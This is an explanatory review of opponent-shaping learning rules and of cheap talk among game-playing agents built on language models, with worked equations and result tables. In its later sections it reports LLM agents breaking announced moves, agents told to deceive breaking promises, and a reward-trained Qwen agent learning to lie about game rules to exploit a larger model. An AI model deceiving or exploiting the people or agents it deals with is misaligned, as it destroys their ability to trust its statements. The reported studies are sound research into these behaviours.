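Two networks that train only with each other have no successful neighbour to copy, but each can affect what the other learns. If one always defects, the other learns to defect too, but if it returns cooperation for cooperation, the other may learn to cooperate. Opponent shaping takes this effect into account during learning ("opponent" here means any other learner, including one with partly shared interests). Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the method that Cao and colleagues suggested for their test, was the first such algorithm in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

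### One step ahead

Let θ₁ be the list of numbers that determines an agent's policy, and θ₂ the same for its partner. *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from this pair of policies, and *V*₂ is the partner's. An ordinary learner, which the LOLA literature calls a naive learner, treats θ₂ as fixed and takes a small step in the direction that raises *V*₁ fastest:

Δθ₁ = δ∇₁*V*₁

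Here δ is the step size, and the gradient ∇₁*V*₁ gives the rate at which *V*₁ changes with each number in θ₁.

A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner about to take a step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂*V*₂, where η is the partner's step size. It then tries to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the partner has learned. If the partner's step is small, this is approximately

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂*V*₁

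The added part multiplies each change in the partner's policy by what that change is worth to the agent. The agent has some control over it, because the direction in which the partner learns depends on how the agent plays. Substituting the partner's step and differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA rule:

Δθ₁ = δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

Foerster and colleagues simplify slightly here by ignoring the effect of θ₁ on ∇₂*V*₁. In the extra term, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much the agent would gain from changes in its partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how the agent's own policy affects the partner's incentive to make those changes. The term therefore pushes the agent towards behaviour that gives the partner an incentive to change its policy in ways that benefit the agent.

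### Why reciprocity can pay

A simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 shows the term at work. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *q* in every round and ignores the past. The agent cooperates with probability *c* if the partner has just cooperated and *d* if it has just defected, so its overall rate of cooperation is *p* = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*. Over a long game the average payoffs are

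*V*₁ = 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq* and *V*₂ = 1 + 4*p* − *q* − *pq*

If *q*, *c* and *d* all start at 0.5, the slope of *V*₂ with respect to *q* is −1.5, so the partner is learning to defect. If the agent instead used 0.9 for *c* and 0.1 for *d*, the slope would be +1.3 and the partner would learn to cooperate. From the starting point, the agent's two options look like this:

| Effect per unit of change | Raising *c* | Raising *d* |
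|---|---|---|
| On the agent's payoff, with the partner fixed | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| On the partner's incentive to cooperate | +3 | −4 |
| Total under LOLA, with η = 0.1 | +0.30 | −2.15 |

A naive learner uses only the top row, so it lowers both cooperation probabilities and ends up always defecting. The LOLA agent also adds the partner's incentive, multiplied by η and by 3.5, the value to the agent of more cooperation from the partner. It therefore cooperates more after cooperation and less after defection, moving towards tit-for-tat.

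Generosity lowers the agent's reward now and raises it only after the partner has learned from it. If the partner learned more slowly, with η below about 0.07, the immediate reduction would outweigh the later gain, and the LOLA agent would lower *c* as well.

### The original results

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each combination of actions in the previous round. Each agent received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and its partner received −3. After training, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, across 50 training runs. The LOLA agents' policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners.

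These agents computed their gradients exactly, from both players' policies and payoffs. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs did a little worse, at −1.17. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which looks back at results that surprised researchers, describes the agents' tit-for-tat as a spontaneous rediscovery.

Foerster and colleagues also asked whether an agent would want to use LOLA if it could choose its learning rule. The average rewards per round were:

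| Agent's rule | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more in both columns. When a more elaborate version, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, played against a LOLA agent, both did slightly worse than two ordinary LOLA agents. The researchers left open whether an opponent could exploit LOLA by searching more widely without gradients.

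The LOLA agents exchanged no messages, and each saw only what both had done in the previous round. They still collected about 94% of the possible gain over mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Messages could add little to that, so the game is a poor choice for the test Cao and colleagues had in mind. Chicken or the Alternator Game would be more revealing, because players in those games also have to settle who gets the better deal first.

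LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. This flaw matters most when two LOLA agents meet, because each is then wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, describes such agents as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. The extra term in LOLA's update can also push agents away from a solution that neither had any reason to leave.

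### What LOLA might do with a symbol

The extra term in the LOLA rule applies to the symbols an agent sends as well as to actions such as cooperating, provided θ₁ determines both. The term is therefore relevant to the problem that neither side gains by communicating first.

In the coin game from the discussion of learned codes, both agents expect ½ + ½*xy*, where *x* is how informative the speaker's symbols are and *y* is how far the listener acts on them. When the listener ignores the symbols, *y* is 0 and an ordinary speaker has no incentive to change *x*. The LOLA rule gives the speaker a total incentive of

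½*y* + ¼η*x*

If *x* is 0.1 by chance and *y* is 0, this is η/40, which is small but positive. The speaker therefore makes its symbols clearer because it anticipates that the listener will learn to use them. The LOLA speaker stays unchanged only if *x* and *y* are both exactly 0.

Suppose that the speaker wants the listener to guess wrong. The speaker's reward is then ½ − ½*xy*, and the extra term becomes −¼η*x*, so the LOLA speaker makes its symbols less informative before the listener has begun to use them. Looking ahead should therefore help communication where both sides benefit from it and make it disappear sooner where they don't.

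### The closest test with messages

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) studied cases between these extremes. In their game, two agents each have a target on a circle. The sender sees a target and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

The angle *b* between the two agents' targets determines how much their interests conflict. At 0° the agents want the same point, and at 180° the targets are opposite each other, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. If the messages carry no information, each agent loses 90° on average, which is the baseline for measuring communication.

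Comparing losses avoids a problem with the older measures, because symbols can carry information and influence the receiver yet leave it worse off than with no message. Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish this manipulation from communication that benefits both sides.

They found that ordinary self-interested learners did communicate when their interests partly conflicted, and that they communicated more the closer their interests were. An example suggests why. Suppose *b* is 60°, with the sender's target at 100° and the receiver's at 160°. If the sender reveals its target, the receiver can go straight to 160°. The sender then loses 60°, which is still better than 90°. If *b* were 120°, the sender would lose 120° by revealing its target, and would do better to send nothing useful. Even at 60°, the sender has an incentive to shift its report in its own favour, as in Crawford and Sobel's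 game.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game in which Cao and colleagues had found no useful cheap talk between self-interested agents. They concluded that communication emerges in this game only if both agents benefit from it, and they obtained it after changing the game slightly. The earlier failure therefore does not generalize to all self-interested learners.

All of these agents learned by standard methods. *Selfish Emergent Communication*, an earlier draft of the work, also tested LOLA and reported that it made communication more stable and more successful, especially where interests conflicted more. The 2021 paper contains no LOLA experiment.

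The messages in the circle game also conveyed only hidden information. The receiver alone chose the point, so an agent had nothing to propose, and the game ended after one choice, so threats were impossible. The experiments answer the narrower form of Cao and colleagues' question, whether self-interested learners can learn to use free symbols at all. They do not show whether such learners would invent offers and threats like those of S#.

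### Shaping without the partner's parameters

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, and it needs the partner's parameters to do so. Foerster and colleagues also tried replacing the true parameters with a model fitted to the partner's moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, in which two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to estimate them.

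M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), from 2022, does not need a model of how the partner learns. It treats a long series of games as one larger game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next game and the score is the total across the series. If exploiting the partner in one game makes it defect in later ones, the total falls, and M-FOS learns not to do it. According to *AI Finds A Way*, in the Prisoner's Dilemma M-FOS found on its own a solution that game theorists had only recently identified. In small games, however, it still observes the partner's policy directly.

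Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2025, achieves a similar effect by changing one quantity in a standard algorithm. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in the same situation. Write *A* for the agent's own advantage and *B* for its partner's. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets it out, the method replaces *A*ₜ, for two players, with

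*A*ₜ + βγ(Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*ₖ)*B*ₜ

where γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the shaping, and the sum runs over earlier steps *k*. The bracket is positive if things have gone better than expected for the agent so far. Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, and that βγ is 1. If the bracket is 2, cooperating scores −1 + 2 × 3 = 5 and becomes more likely. If the bracket is −2, it scores −7 and becomes less likely. Good treatment leads to good treatment in return, and bad to bad.

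Duque and colleagues derived this formula from the goal of influencing the partner rather than writing reciprocity in directly, but it still looks much more like a designed rule than the original LOLA equation does. It works with continuous actions, partial views of the environment and more than two agents, but it needs an estimate of what each action is worth to the partner. It has no separate term for messages.

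With learning-aware policy gradients (COALA-PG), the agent uses only its own history during play. Its memory spans many games, so it can track how its partner's play changes as the partner learns. Training credits an action in one game with its consequences in later games, including those that arise because the partner learned from it. Self-interested agents trained this way have been reported to cooperate, again through actions rather than a message channel. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) continues this work, also with agents that act on their own history.

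### A learning rule found by training

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, DUOS. It trains a learning rule, whereas Foerster and colleagues derived theirs. A small network plays the game, and a second network determines how the first changes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the playing network uses a fixed policy for a match of 20 rounds. The second network then receives as input how often each situation came up, what the partner did in it and what reward DUOS got. It raises or lowers the chance of cooperating in each of the five situations before the next match. The researchers trained this second network over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, selecting for high reward over the whole lifetime, and then froze it. In a new lifetime, only the playing network changes, starting from a random policy.

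DUOS behaved very differently with different partners. A naive learner cooperated in about half of the rounds at first and in 92.9% by the end of 50 matches, when DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. To check that this came from shaping, the researchers replayed each lifetime with DUOS using its fixed final policy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated only 14.1% of the time, so its cooperation in the original runs came from the way DUOS's policy changed over the lifetime.

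When DUOS played a copy of itself, both players cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the lifetime and 99.8% at the end. The curves were similar when the two copies came from separate training runs.

DUOS's cooperation with its copies is not evidence of what purely self-interested training would produce. Lifetimes against a copy made up 40% of the initial training mix, and in those lifetimes each agent received the average of both agents' payoffs as its reward. Apart from a factor of two, this is the prosocial reward that made cheap talk work for Cao and colleagues. DUOS's treatment of the naive learner shows, however, that it is hardly prosocial in general.

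Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in a tournament against other shaping methods in five games. DUOS had the best average score, and came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma despite earning less than its partner in six of eight pairings. Their reconstruction of COALA-PG came last in that game, but they reconstructed only the version trained purely to shape others, so the result is weak evidence about the method. They left out Advantage Alignment because they could not reproduce its published results.

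The tournament also exposed two limits. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary REINFORCE and did no visible shaping. In Chicken, DUOS faced M-FOS and another shaper called SHAPER, both of which had trained only against naive learners, which give way. Both drove straight on, and DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma, did not yield either, so they mostly crashed.

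In Chicken, a proposal to take turns might have saved all the agents points, but none of them could make one. Lee and colleagues review more than a dozen shaping methods, but describe none that shapes its partner through messages.

### How the shapers compare with S#

S# also influences its partner by rewarding and punishing it, and it also exploits partners that let it. The differences lie mostly in what each algorithm has to know and how much practice it needs:

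| Algorithm | What it uses about the partner | Practice | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Payoffs, and parameters or a model of them | 4,000 games per update when estimating from play | None |
| M-FOS | Policy, in small games | About 2.8 million lifetimes for the version trained to cooperate with itself | None |
| DUOS | Observed actions | 256,000 lifetimes for a version trained only with itself | None |
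| S# | Payoffs and observed actions | None | 19 phrases |

DUOS needs less information about its partner than S# does. It works without access to the partner's payoffs, which S# needs to compute its plans and to determine how long to punish. The original form of LOLA needs far more information than either because it requires the partner's parameters, which a human partner does not have.

S# is still faster. The version of DUOS trained only with itself took nine or ten matches, or almost 200 rounds, to reach full cooperation from a random policy, while S# usually reaches cooperation within a game of about 50 rounds. The comparable version of M-FOS cooperated almost completely from the first match, but only after millions of training lifetimes. Each DUOS rule is also trained on a particular game, whereas S# needs only the payoffs of a new game. The DUOS rule trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma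 worked tolerably in Chicken, earning 1.81 points per round in a tournament without SHAPER, but a rule trained on Chicken earned 2.11.

It is hardest to compare how S# and the shapers perform with unfamiliar partners, because nobody has entered them in the same tournament. LOLA earned the highest average in the Prisoner's Dilemma against several older learning algorithms, but each pairing lasted 1,000 games of 200 rounds. DUOS did well against other shapers and against copies from other training runs. S++ did well against a larger field, even in games of 100 rounds, and S# later played people. Neither Foerster and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested their agents with people, who would have to play hundreds of rounds before a shaper had taught them anything.

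The partners an algorithm trains with can matter more than its ability to shape them. Ordinary M-FOS, which had learned to exploit naive learners, got almost the lowest score in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it played a copy of itself. Two copies of S++ also start by trying to bully each other, but they stop within the same game as their aspiration levels fall. A shaper that never trained with a partner like itself has no such rule to make it stop.

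## Agents built on language models

Unlike the opponent shapers, which could not send messages, agents built on language models can send any sentence, and they have largely learned what sentences mean before the game starts. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to follow instructions. To play a game, it takes in the rules and the history as text and writes back a message or a move.

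Agents built on language models are a third case, alongside designed and learned protocols. They have learned how speech acts such as promises, threats and apologies work from training text that contains a vast number of them, often with an account of what people did next. The designers of S# gave it a fixed list of phrases and a rule for answering proposals. Language-model agents were given neither, and they don't have to build a code out of meaningless symbols.

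A shared language solves the problem that neither side gains from a channel until the other uses it. Two copies of an English-speaking model can use the channel from the first round because "I will cooperate" already means the same to both. But if they promise to cooperate and then do so, their success cannot answer Cao and colleagues' question, because the models learned the protocol from people rather than developing it through reward.

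These agents can show how much a shared language helps players with conflicting interests cooperate. An agent may understand what a promise is and still have no reason to keep one.

### One sentence before each move

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026), Nunzio Lorè, Hongan Zhu and Babak Heydari tested how exchanging messages affects play between small language models. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken (which they call Snowdrift), the Stag Hunt and Harmony, in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Each pair played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In half of the pairs, both agents wrote one sentence before every move and saw the partner's sentence only after writing their own. The researchers presented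 each game in six ways, for example as a business or an environmental matter, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

The main measure was switching, the share of rounds in which an agent's move differed from its previous one. Messages cut it from 63.8% to 18.9%. They significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, and increased it in five.

Less switching does not mean more cooperation. Two agents that always defect never switch, and two that take turns perfectly in the Alternator Game switch in every round. Lorè and colleagues therefore also counted what the agents settled on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents cooperated in 42.2% of rounds without messages and 72.3% with them. Across the four games, joint choice of the action that is cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose by 26 to 30 points. The models differed a great deal, as the figures for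 the Prisoner's Dilemma show:

| Model | Switching, silent | Switching, with messages | Cooperation, silent | Cooperation, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% | 43.7% | 90.5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% | 71.8% | 82.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% | 70.5% | 79.8% |

Most of the average effect comes from Qwen and Granite, whose silent play was very odd. Over the four games, 91.5% of silent Qwen agents changed their move in every round, even in Harmony, where switching makes no sense. In Chicken and Harmony, both agents in a pair usually changed together, so they cooperated in one round and defected in the next. Two tit-for-tat players would not do this, because once both had cooperated they would keep cooperating. A tendency to avoid repeating the last move would explain the pattern, though the researchers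 did not test that. For these two models, messages may have helped more by interrupting this switching than by resolving a conflict of interest.

The labels are another reason for caution. The letter A always stood for the cooperative action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so anything that made the models choose A more often would have looked like cooperation.

### Does the content matter?

A message could steady an agent because of what the partner wrote, or simply because there was some text before the move. To separate these, Lorè and colleagues took decisions from finished games, kept the history fixed and replaced only the latest message. One replacement was a string of irrelevant facts, beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green." They then calculated from the model's action probabilities how likely it was to switch. The table gives the reduction in points compared with no message, so a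 negative number means more switching:

| Text before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Irrelevant facts, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| The same facts, presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Content mattered to all four models: a real message from the partner steadied them more than nonsense did. But only Qwen was clearly steadier with a real message than with either silence or plainly labelled filler. Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points over whole games, and its partner's latest message explains none of that drop. The cause may be earlier messages, or the agent's own sentences, which it can see and may try to act consistently with.

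A second test combined two standard messages with the partner's last move. In the friendly message, the partner said it would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome, and in the selfish one, that it would put its own score first. Compared with the friendly message, the selfish one made Gemma 11.9 percentage points more likely to switch if the partner had just cooperated and 24.3 points less likely if it had just defected. In all four models, the effect of a message depended on the partner's recent behaviour, which suggests that the models compare what a partner says with what it does.

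In the third test, the researchers found the component of Qwen's internal activity that distinguishes friendly from selfish messages, and removed it each time the model chose a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Removing it at the most sensitive layer raised switching from 6.0% to 70.0%. They did not remove a random component for comparison, so other damage of the same size might have had a similar effect.

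Some evidence suggests that the content of messages also matters less than one might expect when people play with an AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, in which people cooperated in 87.1% of decisions that followed a proposal to cooperate. That was 2.5 percentage points more than after other messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

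### Promises that models keep and break

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of agents built on Gemma 3 12B play 30 rounds of the 0-1-3-5 Prisoner's Dilemma, with a 10% chance that the game would reverse each chosen move. Explanation is especially useful in this setting because an agent cannot otherwise tell whether its partner defected by accident or on purpose.

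Messages made ordinary agents more forgiving. After a round of mutual defection, their chance of returning to cooperation rose from 0.09 to 0.22. In one game without messages, two agents retaliated out of step with each other until both gave up on cooperation around round 20. In a game with messages, one agent wrote "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward" as it defected, and both soon returned to cooperation. These agents composed such messages themselves instead of using a ready-made phrase, as S# does.

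Ordinary agents, instructed only to maximise their payoff, broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents instructed to deceive broke 84%. The second figure mainly measures obedience, but it allowed the researchers to test how deception affected an agent's score. Deceptive agents did worse, averaging 1.69 points per round against an ordinary agent, while two ordinary agents averaged 2.33 each.

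The low rate for ordinary agents does not hold in general. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) let Mistral-Nemo, also a 12-billion-parameter model, send only the word "cooperate" or "defect" before each move. The model's move contradicted its message in a median of 70% of rounds, although it had not been instructed to deceive. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards agreeableness, the rate fell to between 0 and 10%, but the same shift made the model much easier to exploit in a separate test without messages.

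Results from models of this size say little about what larger ones do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine more recent models in six single-round games. The models departed from an announced action in 56.6% of cases on average:

| Model | Departures from the announcement |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% |
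| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% |

The researchers told each model what it had announced instead of letting it choose, and they tested every possible combination of announcements, including foolish ones. "Promise" is therefore too strong a word for most of these announcements. The models departed from the announced action 72.9% of the time when doing so would help the agent without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would help the agent at the group's expense. The second case is closer to what people mean by breaking a promise. The prompts also told the models to maximise their own outcome.

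### Models that make their own announcements

In a July 2026 follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models write their own announcements and play for ten rounds. Groups of five agents used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing those of the agents before it, and then acted.

One of the six games, the Diner's Dilemma, is in effect a Prisoner's Dilemma for five. The diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs 2 and gives 5 points of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs 8 and gives 10. Each diner's payoff is enjoyment minus a fifth of the bill:

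| The other four order | Payoff for ordering cheap | Payoff for ordering expensive |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| All expensive | −1.8 | 2.0 |

Ordering expensive always pays 3.8 more, yet everyone would be better off if all ordered cheap.

GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in this game, but only 15.3% of the time in Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% in Weakest Link to 61.9% in a game where someone has to volunteer to give up some reward. Llama 4 Maverick's ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. A single rate of honesty would therefore be misleading for any of these models. In the games with the highest rates, the private plan usually already included breaking the announcement.

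Agents can break most of their announcements without exploiting each other. When Llama agents dined together, they broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing expensive dishes and then ordering cheap ones. They earned 2.99 each, almost the best possible shared outcome. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive dishes throughout and earned 2.00.

Honesty does not bring cooperation either. In a game where Claude and GPT agents announced what they would order at a shared meal, both began by announcing a cheap dish and ordering an expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing expensive dishes. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a 5-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2.00. Repetition had made their announcements reliable, but they still did not cooperate. S# also keeps most of its promises, but it has a plan that makes cooperation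 worthwhile and a punishment that discourages partners from abandoning it.

This is harder in groups of five, because an agent that retaliates by ordering an expensive dish hurts all the others, including those who kept their word. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found a similar problem in a four-player version of Cleanup, the apple-picking game. Allowing messages raised the earnings of one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones from 3.76 to 7.13 per round, and lowered the others' earnings from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43.1% of the rounds in which the deceptive agent picked apples, it had promised to clean, and the others couldn't withhold the benefits of their cleaning from it alone. The same kind of deception had not benefited the deceptive agent in the two-player game.

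Sharing a language did not ensure cooperation in mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive one regardless. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Separately trained networks often fail to understand each other because they use different codes. These agents all understood the words but differed in how much weight they gave an announcement.

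Shi and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates for systems in ordinary use. They prompted each agent to plan its action and its announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Newer models, or the same models asked to act as they announced, might behave quite differently.

### What reward training does to talk

In the experiments described so far, the language models had no extra training on the games they played. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models further on the rewards from social dilemmas. One of their games, Trust-and-Split, derives from the negotiation game of Cao and colleagues. It combines most of what is needed to study Cao and colleagues' question: self-interested agents, free messages, a repeated game and a learning algorithm that shapes its partner.

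Each round starts with ten coins. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. A player can't tell whether its hand has won without learning its partner's. Each player sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same moment. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. At the end of every round, the game reveals the hands and the claims, so the players can detect a lie before the next round.

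If both players always claim all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the winner of the round and 5 to the loser, for an average of 27.5. If only the winner claims them, the payoffs are 100 and 0, which average 50 per player over many rounds. But in any one round, a loser who also claims all ten coins gets 5 points instead of 0. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players need to talk to know how to cooperate.

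The researchers first gave each agent only its own reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in Trust-and-Split and in two games without messages, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly and then each claimed all the coins.

This mixture is quite different from the empty messages of Cao and colleagues' self-interested agents, and it probably reflects where the language came from. An untrained model tends to answer truthfully when asked about its hand, and reward gives it no reason to stop if its partner claims everything whatever the answer. When the partner did respond to messages, the agents learned to lie. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that did not learn during the experiment and ran at a low reasoning setting. After about 50 training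 steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit the larger model. In some rounds, it insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have the coins, and the larger model gave in. A single training run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

The researchers then compared self-interested and prosocial versions of Qwen 2.5 7B with a shaping version, which they trained with Advantage Alignment:

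| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Self-interested | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Prosocial | Self-interested | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Shaping | Shaping | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Shaping | Self-interested | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Shaping | Prosocial | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The prosocial agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit. The shaping agents gave up some of the reward from cooperation to protect themselves from exploitation. They claimed nearly everything when they held the winning hand and nearly nothing when they didn't, and they retaliated against greedy partners. In one game, a shaping agent answered a greedy claim with one of its own, then went back to cooperating once its partner did. The shaping agents also took somewhat more than their share from agents that never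 retaliated.

In a further, more impressive test, the researchers froze a shaping agent and trained a new self-interested agent against it, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. This time the learner found no way to exploit its partner and learned to cooperate, because cooperation now brought it the highest reward. S#'s trigger strategies are meant to have the same effect, but a designer worked out the punishment in advance.

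Two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the method worked very well when it succeeded. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, collapsed into malformed text, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. The method also needed to compare games that started with the same hands, to separate good play from luck. Without that step, the average reward in Trust-and-Split fell to 27.0. As in earlier work with Advantage Alignment, training needed information about the partner's rewards.

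This result comes closer to settling Cao and colleagues' question than any experiment with small networks, because self-interested agents did end up cooperating with the help of free messages. The agents learned from reward and shaping when to be generous and when to retaliate. But they could say "I have rock" in English before training began, and their messages mattered mainly as reports of hidden hands, while they made threats through their claims.

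Training on reward can be a poor way to teach social skill, even to a model that already has language. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on games in which players have hidden roles and try to sway each other's votes. Rewarding only the final win or loss did not reliably make the models better at this, but they improved when the training also rewarded them for reading other players correctly and influencing them. These games are contests between sides rather than social dilemmas, but in both, a reward given only at the end provides little information about which sentence helped.

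### Codes and rules of their own

One could test whether English makes these agents a special case by taking it away. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) told agents to communicate by sending exactly ten numbers of up to three digits, with no explanation. The agents used GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and played the same four kinds of game as Lorè and colleagues' agents, for one round or ten.

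The models favoured a few numbers. In single-round games, the five most common made up between 65% and 100% of those sent, depending on the model and the game. Most of these favourites came from the payoff table. GPT-4o mostly sent 1s and 0s in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 5s in Harmony, where 5 is the payoff for mutual cooperation. In games with more rounds, the models usually favoured even fewer numbers.

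Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's move depended on the most common number it had received. In single rounds it did in 21 of 60 cases, far more than chance would produce. When a computer supplied truly random numbers instead, it did in none of 53 cases. But when the researchers asked some agents for random numbers without mentioning communication, moves depended on those numbers in 23 of 57 cases, so the instruction to communicate made no visible difference to the listener. The agents seem to have reacted to familiar numbers from the payoff table rather than agreed on a code.

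Restricting agents to numbers also had an unpredictable effect on cooperation, rather than simply weakening the effect of English. In the last round of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of DeepSeek agents with a selfish personality cooperated at least 88% of the time when they exchanged numbers and 18% when they used English. GPT-4o agents cooperated more with English than with numbers.

The designers told the agents to communicate and chose the message format, the speaking order and each agent's personality. They did not train the models on the results of play, so any code had to form within ten rounds. Cao and colleagues' agents, by contrast, started without a language but played millions of games.

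Models have had more success at writing rules in plain language. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, lets them propose arrangements such as contracts, vote on the proposals and decide whether to accept the winner. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get every agent to cooperate, especially with contracts. In a trust game, most models managed to write one between 50% and 67% of the time, and Claude did so 83% of the time.

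Here the models wrote the terms of their agreements themselves, whereas people had to write the terms for the reinforcement learners that signed contracts. The benchmark still supplied the procedure for proposing, voting and accepting, so the agents did not decide what counted as making an agreement.
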